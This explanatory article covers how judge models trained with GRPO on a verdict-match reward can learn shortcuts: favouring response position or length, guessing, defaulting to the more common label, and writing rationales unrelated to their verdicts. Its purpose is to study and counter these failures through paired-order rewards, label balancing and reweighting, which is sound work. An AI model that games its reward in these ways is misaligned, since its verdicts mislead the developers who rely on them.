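# Shortcut learning in the reinforcement-learning training of judge models

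## How judge models are trained on matching verdicts

A judge model is a language model that evaluates the responses of other language models. It reads a prompt and one or more responses, writes out its reasons, called the rationale, and ends with a verdict. The verdict is "A" or "B" when it compares two responses, and "correct" or "incorrect" when it checks one. Researchers also call judge models generative reward models, because they often use the verdicts as rewards when training another model.

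Developers commonly train judges by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, a rule scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual rule gives one point if the verdict matches the recorded answer and zero otherwise, regardless of the rationale. A judge can therefore score well by comparing the responses, or through shortcut learning, in which it relies on a feature that merely correlates with the right answer in the training data, such as the order or length of the responses.

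### The judging task

An illustration in *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges on a prompt that asks for the numbers 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. The first response is "9.9, 9.11, 9.01", and the second is "The answer is 9.11, 9.9, 9.01." The judge trained in the paper picks the first response. Its rationale credits the second with better format but notes that 9.9 is larger than 9.11. An ordinary judge picks the second response, and its rationale cites "better formatting and accuracy" but includes no check of the answer.

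Developers use judge models to evaluate responses because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics compare a response with a reference answer, which open-ended questions lack. Developers also use judges to choose among candidate answers. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that judges also supply rewards during training.

Judges matter most in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules to score mathematics and code when training its influential reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It kept neural reward models out of that part of the training because it had seen models learn to exploit them. But fixed rules need an answer that a program can check. For proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers, practitioners use learned rewards instead. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes these as fragile because length and option order can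 sway them, and in some cases a single token can fool them. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that its developers still trained a judge that writes its verdict, then optimised their model against it so that they could train it on tasks that no program can grade.

Older reward models are language models in which a layer that outputs a single number replaces the text-producing layer, so their scores come without reasons. A judge that writes its reasons at least gives a developer something to inspect.

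A pairwise judge reads two responses together and picks one, while a pointwise judge reads a single response and gives it a score or a label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, classify judges by output instead. They call their judge pointwise because it scores each response separately, although it may read several at once. The input matters more for shortcuts, because a judge that sees only one response cannot favour the first of two. It can still favour long responses or whichever label is more common in its training data.

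### Preference pairs and gold labels

A pairwise judge is trained on preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt, two responses and a gold label, which is the verdict treated as correct. The label indicates which response is better, usually without a reason.

Labels can come from human annotators, stronger models, or rule-based checkers. Human annotators labeled PandaLM, a test set that covers subjective qualities such as clarity and formality as well as instruction-following. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a training set of about 420,000 pairs, and GPT-4o chose the better response in 80,000 of them. Another 180,000 or so came largely from questions with checkable answers. The developers had small models answer each of these questions several times, checked the responses with a rule-based checker, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one.

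A developer can also make one response worse on purpose. Whitehouse and colleagues had a model write a "noisy" variant of a user's instruction and then answer the variant. They treated that answer as worse than an answer to the original instruction, so they needed no annotator to label the pair.

"Gold" is thus a conventional name for labels that vary considerably in quality. A label from GPT-4o reflects that model's judgment, including its mistakes. A rule-checked label is far more certain but covers only the final answer. When a pair is made by deliberately worsening one response, the two responses may also differ in ways that have little to do with quality, and a judge could learn to detect those differences instead.

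### GRPO and the verdict-match reward

Most of these judges learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an output ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares outputs with one another. For a pairwise judge, one training step goes like this:

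1. The judge reads a preference pair and writes a group of $G$ outputs, each with its own rationale and verdict. Because sampling is random, the outputs differ.
2. A program extracts each verdict and compares it with the gold label.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. The algorithm applies that one number to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the output. A positive advantage pushes the probability of each token up, a negative one pushes it down.

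The score in the second step is the verdict-match reward. Writing $v_i$ for the verdict of output $i$ and $v^*$ for the gold label, it is

$$R_i = \mathbf{1}[v_i = v^*],$$

which equals 1 when the two agree and 0 when they do not. The advantage is then

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Training keeps the updates small in two ways. It caps how far a single step can move a token's probability, and it penalises the judge for diverging from a reference copy of itself.

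Suppose a group has eight outputs and six reach the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If only two of the eight are right, each right output gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct verdict therefore counts for more when the judge rarely reaches it. When all eight outputs reach the same verdict, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the pair doesn't train the judge toward either verdict. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the other outputs from the same prompt.

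Some developers use rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Under this formula the advantages are the same either way, because subtracting the mean removes any added constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of scale.

The second step works only if the output contains a verdict, and some outputs don't. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that capping outputs at 4,096 tokens lowered its judge's score on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, from 88.3 to 83.7, because some outputs ended before the verdict.

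In the fourth step, the rationale receives credit based only on the verdict. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, point out that the words in which a judge chooses its criteria get the same credit as all the others. If a rationale rests on a false claim but the verdict happens to be right, training reinforces the false claim along with the rest.

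Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, show the consequence with a short piece of algebra. Let $x$ stand for the prompt with its two responses, $r$ for a rationale, and $\pi$ for the probabilities with which the judge produces its outputs. The expected reward on one pair is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(r,v)\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}[v=v^*] \;=\; \sum_r \pi(r, v^*\mid x) \;=\; \pi(v^*\mid x).$$

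Summing over every rationale that could come before the right verdict leaves only the probability of that verdict. Two judges with the same probability of reaching it earn the same reward, even if one writes careful comparisons and the other writes nonsense.

This kind of training can still produce meaningful rationales. The judge writes its rationale first, so the rationale can affect the verdict, and a rationale that leads to better verdicts will earn more reward. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this. Its method trains a judge to label each step of a solution as well as the final outcome, but rewards only the outcome label. Its argument is that when a correct outcome label depends on tracking which steps are valid, training selects for rationales that track them. But if the judge can predict the label in an easier way, the pressure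 to check the steps weakens or disappears.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Training judges this way began to spread quickly in the spring of 2025. Until then, developers had mostly prompted a strong model such as GPT-4 to act as judge, or trained a smaller model to copy judgments that a stronger one had written. Some also used preference optimisation, collecting better and worse judgments of the same pair and training the judge to favour the better ones. With reinforcement learning, developers no longer needed example judgments for the judge to copy. The method suited judging because a program can easily verify a verdict of "A" or "B", as Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe in *J4R*.

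Before Liu and colleagues applied GRPO to a judge that April, they collected written critiques for it to imitate. When the model writing the critiques could not reach the right verdict on its own, they added the correct answer to its prompt. Some of the resulting critiques contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, because the model already had the answer and had less need to work it out.

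Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) made an early direct comparison of the two approaches in *JudgeLRM*. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO on comparisons labelled by GPT-4, and compared them with the same models after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given outputs. On PandaLM's human labels, the larger judge reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 75.1, against 68.0 for the fine-tuned version. On test questions with GPT-4 labels, the gap was much smaller, 84.7 against 83.1. The gain therefore showed mainly on labels from a source the judge had not trained on, which is some evidence that it learned more than GPT-4's habits. Besides matching verdicts, the reward included terms for well-formed output, confidence, and numerical scores close to GPT-4's, but none for whether the reasons were sound. Without the closeness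 and confidence terms, the F1 score on PandaLM fell to 70.4.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) kept imitation as a first stage. Strong models such as OpenAI's o3 wrote reasoning that justified the gold label, and the judge learned to reproduce it. The researchers then trained the judge with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for the right verdict and −1 for anything else. They found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the models' full reasoning ability. *Reward Reasoning Model*, from the same month, used the same reward without any judging rationales to imitate, but it started from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning.

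In September 2026, Hong and colleagues called training on verdict correctness the dominant approach, but others had begun to object to it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a misconception to expect good reasoning to follow from correct outcomes, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes rewarding the reasons as well.

### Shortcut learning

The worry behind these objections predates judge models. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One of their examples is a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned little about pneumonia but could recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token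 visible on the scan. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so knowing the hospital was enough for a fairly good prediction.

An ordinary test would not have caught this. Developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so a cue that predicts the label in the training set also predicts it in the test set. Geirhos and colleagues argue that developers can distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution only by testing on data that differ systematically from the training set. They add that larger datasets do not eliminate the problem.

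A judge's shortcut might be the position of the better response, its length, or a label that appears more often than the other. *JudgeLRM* and *Reward Reasoning Model* both prompt the judge to avoid bias from order and length. But the verdict-match reward does not measure whether the judge follows that instruction, so a guess that matches the gold label gets the same reward as a careful comparison.

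Anyone who trains or assesses such a judge therefore needs to find out whether it guesses and whether its rationale affects its verdict. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. A judge may choose by length and then write a plausible account of accuracy and tone, or it may recognise the better response but give reasons that played no part in the choice.

A comparison in *Reward Reasoning Model* shows that accuracy alone will not settle the second question. The developers used the same data and base models to train a control that gives its verdict without written reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the control scored 90.4 on RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, while the judge that reasons first scored 91.2. The reasoning judge did much better on the mathematics and coding portion, scoring 98.3 against 90.9, but the control did better on the hard chat questions, scoring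 85.1 against 81.1.

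## What the reward pays for guessing

A judge that compares two responses has only two possible verdicts, so faulty reasoning often leads to the right one. In mathematics, a faulty derivation rarely produces the right number, so a correct final answer is good evidence of sound working. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses this difference to argue against outcome-only training, meaning reinforcement learning in which the verdict-match reward is the only signal about the quality of the judging. In the paper's tests, judges often gave flawed reasons for a correct verdict, while models solving mathematics problems seldom reached a correct answer through invalid working.

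One of the paper's examples compares two responses about the causes of the French Revolution. Response A lists economic crisis, social inequality and Enlightenment ideas, while Response B mainly blames the weakness of Louis XVI. The human annotator preferred A because B contains historical inaccuracies. The judge correctly picks A, but its rationale is that both responses are factually correct and A is better organised. It still receives the full reward despite missing the inaccuracies.

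Developers of mathematics models face the same problem with multiple-choice questions. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind the reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 discarded such questions or rewrote them as open ones. Developers of pairwise judges can't do that, because choosing between two responses is the task.

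### How much of the reward is luck

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split a model's chance of success into a part that comes from reasoning and a part that comes from guessing. If a judge knows the better response on a share $k$ of pairs, and its guesses on the rest are right with probability $g$, its expected reward is

$$k + (1-k)\,g.$$

Suppose a judge can identify the correct answer on 40% of pairs and outputs "A" on the rest. If A is the gold label for half of the pairs, those guesses are right half the time, and the judge's average reward is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.70$. Guessing contributes 0.30 of that, so 43% of the rewarded verdicts are lucky guesses.

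If labels are balanced and a judge can solve a fraction $k$ of pairs and guesses the rest, lucky guesses make up $(1-k)/(1+k)$ of its rewarded verdicts. That share is 11% for a judge that can solve 80% of pairs and 82% for one that can solve 10%, so luck matters most on hard pairs and early in training. Luck matters much less on mathematics problems whose answer is a whole number between −100 and 100, where Wang and colleagues put the chance of a correct guess at 0.5%. A model that can solve 40% of such problems and guesses the rest receives an average reward of 0.403, and less than 1% of its rewarded answers are lucky guesses.

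The judge still has a reason to learn. With balanced labels its reward is $(1+k)/2$, so each extra percentage point of knowledge adds half a point of reward. Research on faulty reward signals supports this more moderate reading. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of that research, points out that if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how GRPO behaves when some rewards are wrong. In their model, the direction of learning depends on a single number,

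$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}.$$

Training moves towards good outputs when $J$ is positive, with errors only slowing it down, and towards bad outputs when $J$ is negative. Experiments on Python programming with deliberately corrupted rewards showed the same reversal at $J = 0$.

Treat a sound rationale as the good output. If sound rationales always end in the gold label and unsound ones do so half the time, $J$ is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Blind guessing therefore weakens the signal without reversing it, but a shortcut can reverse it. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that careful comparison matches them on 70% of pairs, while choosing the longer response matches them on 75%. Then $J$ is $0.70 - 0.75 = -0.05$, and training favours the shortcut. The two-answer argument by itself supports only the claim that judges learn slowly. Showing that they learn the wrong thing also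 requires a cue that matches the labels at least as well as careful judging does.

Unsound reasoning need not succeed half the time, either. Guo and colleagues model the chance that flawed reasoning picks the right option out of $n$ as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing and $s$ is the model's tendency to prefer the right option even when its reasoning is flawed. A tempting wrong option lowers $s$. With two options and $\lambda = 0.5$, flawed reasoning succeeds 70% of the time if $s$ is 0.9, but only 35% of the time if $s$ is 0.2.

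They tested the idea by cutting ten-option exam questions to two options, training models on them with GRPO, and then testing the models on ten-option questions. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% after training with the least tempting wrong option, 46.7% with a random one and 47.0% with the most tempting. Under the same three conditions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4%, 52.4% and 53.2%. Most of the difference came from avoiding very weak wrong options. The formula also applies to preference pairs, where almost any argument will lead to the right verdict if the worse response is obviously worse.

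### What each strategy earns

The table below gives the expected reward of several strategies. Under the paired-order reward, which Whitehouse and colleagues used, the judge sees each pair in both orders and earns a reward of 1 only if it is right both times.

The figures are calculated rather than measured. They assume that the judge's outputs are independent and that, if the judge can identify the better response in a pair, it can do so in either order. They also assume that the length rule is as accurate on the pairs where the judge can't identify the better response as it is on all pairs. Let $p$ be the share of pairs whose gold label is A, here 0.5, and $\ell$ the share in which the longer response is better, here 0.6.

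| Strategy | Verdict-match reward | Paired-order reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always say A | $p$ = 0.50 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Pick the longer response | $\ell$ = 0.60 | $\ell$ = 0.60 |
| Know 40%, otherwise say A | $0.4 + 0.6p$ = 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Know 40%, otherwise flip a coin | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Know 40%, otherwise pick the longer | $0.4 + 0.6\ell$ = 0.76 | 0.76 |

Under the verdict-match reward, a judge that always says A receives the same average reward as one that flips a coin. A judge that always picks the longer response receives more, 0.60, which is what it would get by knowing the correct verdict on 20% of the pairs and guessing the rest.

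Uneven labels also reward a judge for always choosing the same position. If A is the gold label for 70% of pairs, always answering A earns 0.70 on average, without any knowledge of the responses. On balanced data, a judge that guesses when it doesn't know the answer has to know it for 40% of pairs to earn that much.

### The pull towards one position

Consider a judge that ignores the responses entirely and says A with probability $q$. When the gold label is A, it is right with probability $q$, and when the label is B, with probability $1-q$. Its expected reward is

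$$R(q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q),$$

and the slope with respect to $q$ is

$$\frac{dR}{dq} = 2p - 1.$$

If 70% of the labels are A, the slope is 0.4. Saying A ten percentage points more often raises the expected reward by 0.04, so the judge maximizes its expected reward by always saying A. If the labels are balanced, the slope is zero and the expected reward is 0.5 whatever $q$ is. Balancing the labels therefore removes the incentive to lean towards A, but it does not penalize a judge that already says A 80% of the time.

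GRPO works with advantages instead of raw rewards, but the conclusion is the same. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that if a share $s$ of a group's outputs is right, each right output has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$. In a large group, the average push on the log-odds of the right verdict (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the wrong one) works out at $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. For the judge above, $s$ is $q$ when the gold label is A and $1-q$ when it is B. The two pushes are equal in size and opposite in direction, so across the whole dataset the average push towards A is

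$$(2p-1)\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

Like the slope, the push is zero when the labels are balanced. It shrinks as the habit becomes stronger. With 70% A labels, the push is 0.20 when $q$ is 0.5 and 0.04 when $q$ is 0.99.

Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any reward that carries no information. When their $J$ is zero, training leaves the existing probabilities unchanged, apart from random drift. Their basic derivation, like the one here, omits the two mechanisms that keep GRPO's updates small. One of these, the penalty for diverging from a reference copy, would tend to preserve any bias the reference copy already has.

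The other device, a cap on how far one training step can move a token's probability, has a less clear effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses the proposal that some models improved at mathematics when trained on random rewards because the cap lets likely tokens gain more probability than unlikely ones. The paper describes the findings on this as conflicting. If the proposal is right, balanced data could even strengthen an existing bias.

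The result also holds only when the judge has no evidence about which response is better, and judges often have some weak evidence. If following that evidence would be right 60% of the time, a judge that always answers A instead averages a reward of 0.50 rather than 0.60, so training discourages the habit even on balanced data. Balanced data don't discourage it on pairs where the judge has no evidence.

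### Rewarding both orders together

The paired-order reward changes the calculation because swapping the responses also swaps the gold label. To be right both times, the judge must say A in one order and B in the other. A judge that says A with probability $q$ regardless of content does this correctly with probability

$$q(1-q).$$

The maximum is 0.25, at $q = 0.5$, and always saying A earns nothing. The original share of A labels no longer matters, because every pair appears once with each label.

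Expected accuracy does not show this difference. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) sorts paired answers by whether both are right, both are wrong, or exactly one is right. For a judge that says A 80% of the time without reading the responses, the shares are 16%, 16% and 68%. Its average accuracy is still 50%, the same as a coin flip. The 68% is its flip rate, the share of pairs on which it prefers a different response after the swap. Biases this large do occur. Jiang and Zhai found that GPT-4.1 said "yes" to 78% of one set of questions about left and right, although "yes" was the correct answer to only half of them.

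A fixed rule that ignores order gets a higher reward than a coin flip under the paired-order reward, even if the rule is unrelated to quality. For example, a judge that always prefers the response whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet picks the same response in both orders, so it is right both times on half of the pairs and wrong both times on the other half. Its average reward is 0.50, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip.

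Length is a rule of this kind, and it often predicts the label somewhat better than chance. Two judges in the table each solve 40% of pairs and guess on the rest. Under the verdict-match reward, the one that guesses by length gets 0.06 more reward than the one that always guesses A. Under the paired-order reward, it gets 0.36 more. The paired-order reward thus removes any gain from guessing by position, but it can make the gain from switching to length six times as large.

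It also strengthens the incentive to learn, at least at first. For a judge that picks A whenever it doesn't know the answer, each extra point of knowledge now earns a full point of reward instead of half. Once the judge guesses by length, each extra point earns only 0.4 under either reward. Whether a particular judge learns or starts guessing by length depends partly on what it already does, because, as Rad and colleagues note, this kind of training can't reinforce an output the model never produces.

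### One group of eight

These averages describe whole datasets. The example below uses invented rationales to show how GRPO treats individual ones. The judge writes eight outputs for the pair about the French Revolution, which has gold label A. Six outputs end in A and two in B, so each A output gets an advantage of +0.58 and each B output gets −1.73, as in the earlier example with six right verdicts.

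| Rationale | Verdict | Outputs | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| B misstates the causes of the revolution | A | 2 | +0.58 |
| Both are accurate, but A is better organised | A | 3 | +0.58 |
| A is better (no reason given) | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| B misstates the causes, but its style is livelier | B | 1 | −1.73 |
| B is more concise | B | 1 | −1.73 |

The two outputs that identify the decisive error get the same advantage as the three that overlook it and the one that gives no reason. Four of the six rewarded rationales are therefore unsound, and they get two thirds of the positive weight. One of the outputs ending in B makes the correct observation about the causes, but training makes that observation less likely along with the rest of the output. Sun and colleagues showed that the expected reward doesn't distinguish between rationales that lead to the same verdict, and the individual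 updates in this group don't either.

Rad and colleagues model each kind of output as having its own adjustable probability, and show that among kinds with the same reward, the one most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. Here, the most common kind would be a rationale claiming that both responses are accurate and A is better organised. But the model considers a single prompt, while a real judge trains on many. On a pair where the better-organised response contains the error, the same reasoning leads to the wrong verdict and receives a negative advantage. Training can distinguish the two kinds of rationale only through pairs where they lead to different verdicts.

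GRPO gives extra weight to rare right verdicts, even when they are lucky guesses. If only one of the eight outputs had the right verdict, A, its advantage would be $\sqrt{7}$, or about +2.65, more than four times the +0.58 above. The extra weight makes sense if the verdict came from unusually good reasoning, but with only two possible answers, it may just as well be a guess.

Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, a variant of GRPO that gives every right output the same weight, however rare it is. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on mathematics. With SignBalance, it scored 35.4% on AQuA, a multiple-choice test, compared with 29.5% with ordinary GRPO, but it scored lower on MATH-500, an open-answer test (53.6% compared with 56.6%). They didn't test judges. SignBalance also wouldn't fix the main problem in the table, because all six outputs ending in A would still get equal weight.

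### When all the outputs agree

Because a unanimous group gives every output an advantage of zero, the judge learns nothing from its verdicts, even when all eight are wrong.

For a judge that says A with probability $q$ on a given pair, the chance of a unanimous group of $G$ outputs is

$$q^G + (1-q)^G.$$

The chance that all eight outputs say A is under 1% when $q$ is 0.5, 43% when $q$ is 0.9 and 92% when $q$ is 0.99. When they all say A, their advantages are zero, so the push towards A weakened as the habit grew. A strong habit is also hard to remove, because a judge that always says A gets zero advantages even on pairs where B is right.

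The paired-order reward has the same problem. A judge that always outputs A earns 0 on every attempt, so training can't favor one attempt over another. If it outputs A 99% of the time, and each attempt consists of one output per order, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right in both orders is only about 8%.

Unanimous groups are common in practice. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that during its judge's training, all the sampled outputs chose the same side in 78% of groups. This agreement doesn't prove the judge was guessing, since a judge that can identify the better response will also choose it consistently. But a reward based only on whether the verdict was correct would have provided no signal in those groups. The developers had the judge also score each response's helpfulness, and they added a reward term for scores close to the labelled ones, so that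 outputs with the same verdict could still receive different rewards.

*EFRame* (2025) warns that when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, minor extra rewards for things like length or format determine the advantages. If eight outputs all reach the right verdict and seven also earn a bonus of 0.1 for being short, the standard deviation of the rewards is only 0.033, and dividing by it gives the longer output an advantage of −2.65. This penalty is heavier than the −1.73 for a wrong verdict in the group above, even though the longer output may contain the most careful comparison. The developers of the Indic model avoided this effect in their judge by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation.

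## Balancing the labels in the training data

Label imbalance, where one gold label is more common than the other, is mostly a problem for pointwise judges. A developer training a pairwise judge can balance the A and B labels by choosing which response goes first. But for a judge that marks single answers or reasoning steps as correct or incorrect, the mix of labels depends on how often another model makes mistakes, and is rarely even.

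### Labelling steps by sampling continuations

*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues at Meta, 2025) gives the fullest account of the problem. The researchers used GRPO and the verdict-match reward to train a judge that checks mathematics solutions one step at a time. The judge reads the problem, the earlier steps and a new step, writes an analysis, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative".

Nobody marks the steps by hand. A solver model writes a solution in steps, and from the end of each step it writes 16 continuations. A program checks the final answers. If $r_j$ is 1 when continuation $j$ reaches the right answer and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated value of step $i$ is

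$$\hat{Q}_i = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j.$$

The researchers tried three ways of turning this value into a label. Abs-Q labels a step correct if $\hat{Q}_i > 0$, so a single successful continuation is enough. Rel-Ratio compares the value with that of the previous step and labels the step correct if $\hat{Q}_i/\hat{Q}_{i-1}$ is above a threshold such as 0.8. Rel-Effective adds a bonus or penalty for how much the step changes the chance that the best of four attempts succeeds, and labels the step correct if the total is positive.

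Abs-Q labels a step "correct" if at least one of 16 continuations succeeds, even if the step contains a mistake that the continuation happens to fix. If the solver succeeds from a given step only 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. This lenient rule probably explains much of the imbalance. With a solver of 1.5 billion parameters, 70.2% of the Abs-Q labels were "correct", compared with 56.5% for Rel-Ratio. The researchers had already dropped problems that the solver always or never got right, but the labels were still unbalanced.

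### What "always correct" earns

In early experiments, Xiong and colleagues saw judges degenerate on uneven data, because a judge could score well by saying "correct" most of the time. They responded by discarding examples with the commoner label until the two labels were equally frequent. The expected rewards show why this helps:

| Judge | 70.2% "correct" labels | 56.5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
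| Always says "correct" | 0.702 | 0.565 | 0.500 |
| Right on 65% of each class | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Right on 75% of each class | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

When the more common label makes up 70.2% of the data, a judge that is right three times out of four on both classes scores only about 5 points higher than one that always gives that label. Balancing the labels widens the gap to 25 points. On the uneven data, the judge in the middle row scores lower than it would by ignoring the steps and always giving the more common label. A judge with equal accuracy on both classes beats the constant answer only if that accuracy exceeds the more common label's share, so the incentive to use the shortcut is strongest early in training, when the judge is still weak.

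### Training without the balancing step

Xiong and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter judges without balancing the labels and tested them on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step. The judge must find that step, or accept the solution if it is sound. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores zero. The accuracies below are averages over the benchmark's four parts, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

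| Labelling rule | Training labels | Flawed solutions (%) | Sound solutions (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abs-Q | Balanced | 55.0 | 52.9 | 53.8 |
| Abs-Q | Unbalanced | 28.4 | 68.7 | 40.0 |
| Rel-Effective | Balanced | 63.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Rel-Effective | Unbalanced | 38.2 | 70.3 | 49.4 |
| Rel-Ratio | Balanced | 58.9 | 62.8 | 60.5 |
| Rel-Ratio | Unbalanced | 35.8 | 72.8 | 47.9 |

Without balancing, the judges accepted more sound solutions but missed far more errors. The score fell partly because it is a harmonic mean, which is lower than the plain average when the two accuracies differ. For Rel-Ratio, the plain average fell from 60.8% to 54.3%, about half as much as the score. On Omni-MATH, one of the two harder parts, the bias towards "correct" did not improve the Rel-Ratio judge's accuracy even on sound solutions, which went from 50.2% to 49.6%. Its accuracy on flawed solutions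 there fell from 49.4% to 29.4%.

Oddly, Rel-Ratio lost almost as much as Abs-Q despite a much milder imbalance. The 56.5% and 70.2% figures come from the smaller solver's data, so the imbalance in this test may have been different. Xiong and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning amplifies the bias until training becomes unstable. If they are right, even a modest excess of one label is worth removing.

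The same thing happens in the other direction. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of mathematics solutions on data in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong. The judge quickly moved towards answering "False" for everything, and sampling the two classes equally solved the problem. Their evidence is training curves rather than a comparison on held-out tests, but the collapse is expected, because always answering "False" would be correct about 75% of the time on this data. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which describes a judge of scientific answers, gives the same reason for using equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

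Imbalance also affects judges that learn by imitation. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system for the Chinese shopping app Taobao, whose judges assess, for example, whether a product tag fits a user's interests. Supervised fine-tuning on severely uneven human labels biased these judges towards the majority class. The developers added examples of rare labels from earlier rounds of annotation and removed some examples of common labels, giving priority to keeping the most recent. They report better accuracy on the rare labels but give no before-and-after figures.

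### Weighting instead of discarding

Equalising a set with 70.2% "correct" labels by discarding examples wastes 40% of the data, and labels can take a lot of computation to produce. Xiong and colleagues needed about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors to label steps with their larger solver. They also suspect that down-sampling reduced their Abs-Q judge's accuracy on held-out steps by changing the mix of examples.

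The alternative is to keep every example and give the rare label more weight. If a share $p$ of the labels is "correct", a developer can multiply the reward by $1/(2p)$ on those examples and by $1/(2(1-p))$ on the rest. The expected reward then equals balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the judge's accuracy on the two classes. For $p = 0.702$, the weights are 0.71 and 1.68, and a judge that always outputs "correct" has an expected reward of 0.50.

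With GRPO, the weight has to multiply the advantage after normalization. All the outputs in a group usually judge the same example and share its gold label, so a weight inside the reward cancels out when the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a solver and a judge together, scales each advantage by the inverse square root of its class's frequency, using a running average over batches. Early on, the solver gets most problems wrong, and with ordinary GRPO the judge soon collapsed into always answering "incorrect".

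Square-root weighting only partly corrects the imbalance. If 90% of the solutions are wrong, the wrong ones still have three quarters of the total weight, whereas full inverse weighting would reduce their share to half. But full weighting gives a label that makes up 5% of the data a weight of 10, so a few mislabelled examples could do a lot of damage. The main ablations in *RL Tango* freeze either the solver or the judge, so the contribution of the weighting is unknown.

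*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recalculates class weights at every training step because the ratio of right to wrong solutions keeps changing as the solver improves. Its model scores a solution from the probability of a single token and writes no rationale, so the result may not apply to judges that reason before scoring.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) directly tested extra reward for the rare label in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*. Their judge labels the sentences of answers to search queries, and 86.86% of their data carried the label "correct". Reinforcement learning on correctness alone made the fine-tuned judge worse at spotting incorrect sentences and at picking out the worst answer. Adding a reward for judging whether each sentence matched its source documents helped it only with picking out the worst answer. The judge improved on both measures only when the researchers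 also added a bonus for catching incorrect sentences and a penalty for missing them. Even then, the F1 score on incorrect sentences rose only from 0.338 to 0.345, so the extra reward mainly kept the training from making the judge worse.

These experiments use different tasks and don't compare weighting with discarding, so it's still unclear which is better. Discarding has stronger evidence, but weighting makes more sense when examples with the rare label are expensive to collect.

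### Signs of a one-sided judge

The training reward rises as the judge moves towards the more common label, so it won't reveal the problem. Overall accuracy won't reveal it either if the test set has the same imbalance. On Ma and colleagues' data, a judge that always says "correct" would be 87% accurate and have an F1 score of 0.93 on the "correct" class, but its F1 score on the "incorrect" class would be zero. They report the F1 score on the "incorrect" class for this reason.

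The most useful check is to measure accuracy on each class separately. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, a judge trained to give its verdict without first reasoning scored 47.9, the same as the unbalanced Rel-Ratio judge. But it accepted about 62% of sound solutions, close to the full version's rate, while the unbalanced judge accepted 73%. Both had become worse at finding errors, but only the unbalanced judge had also become more lenient.

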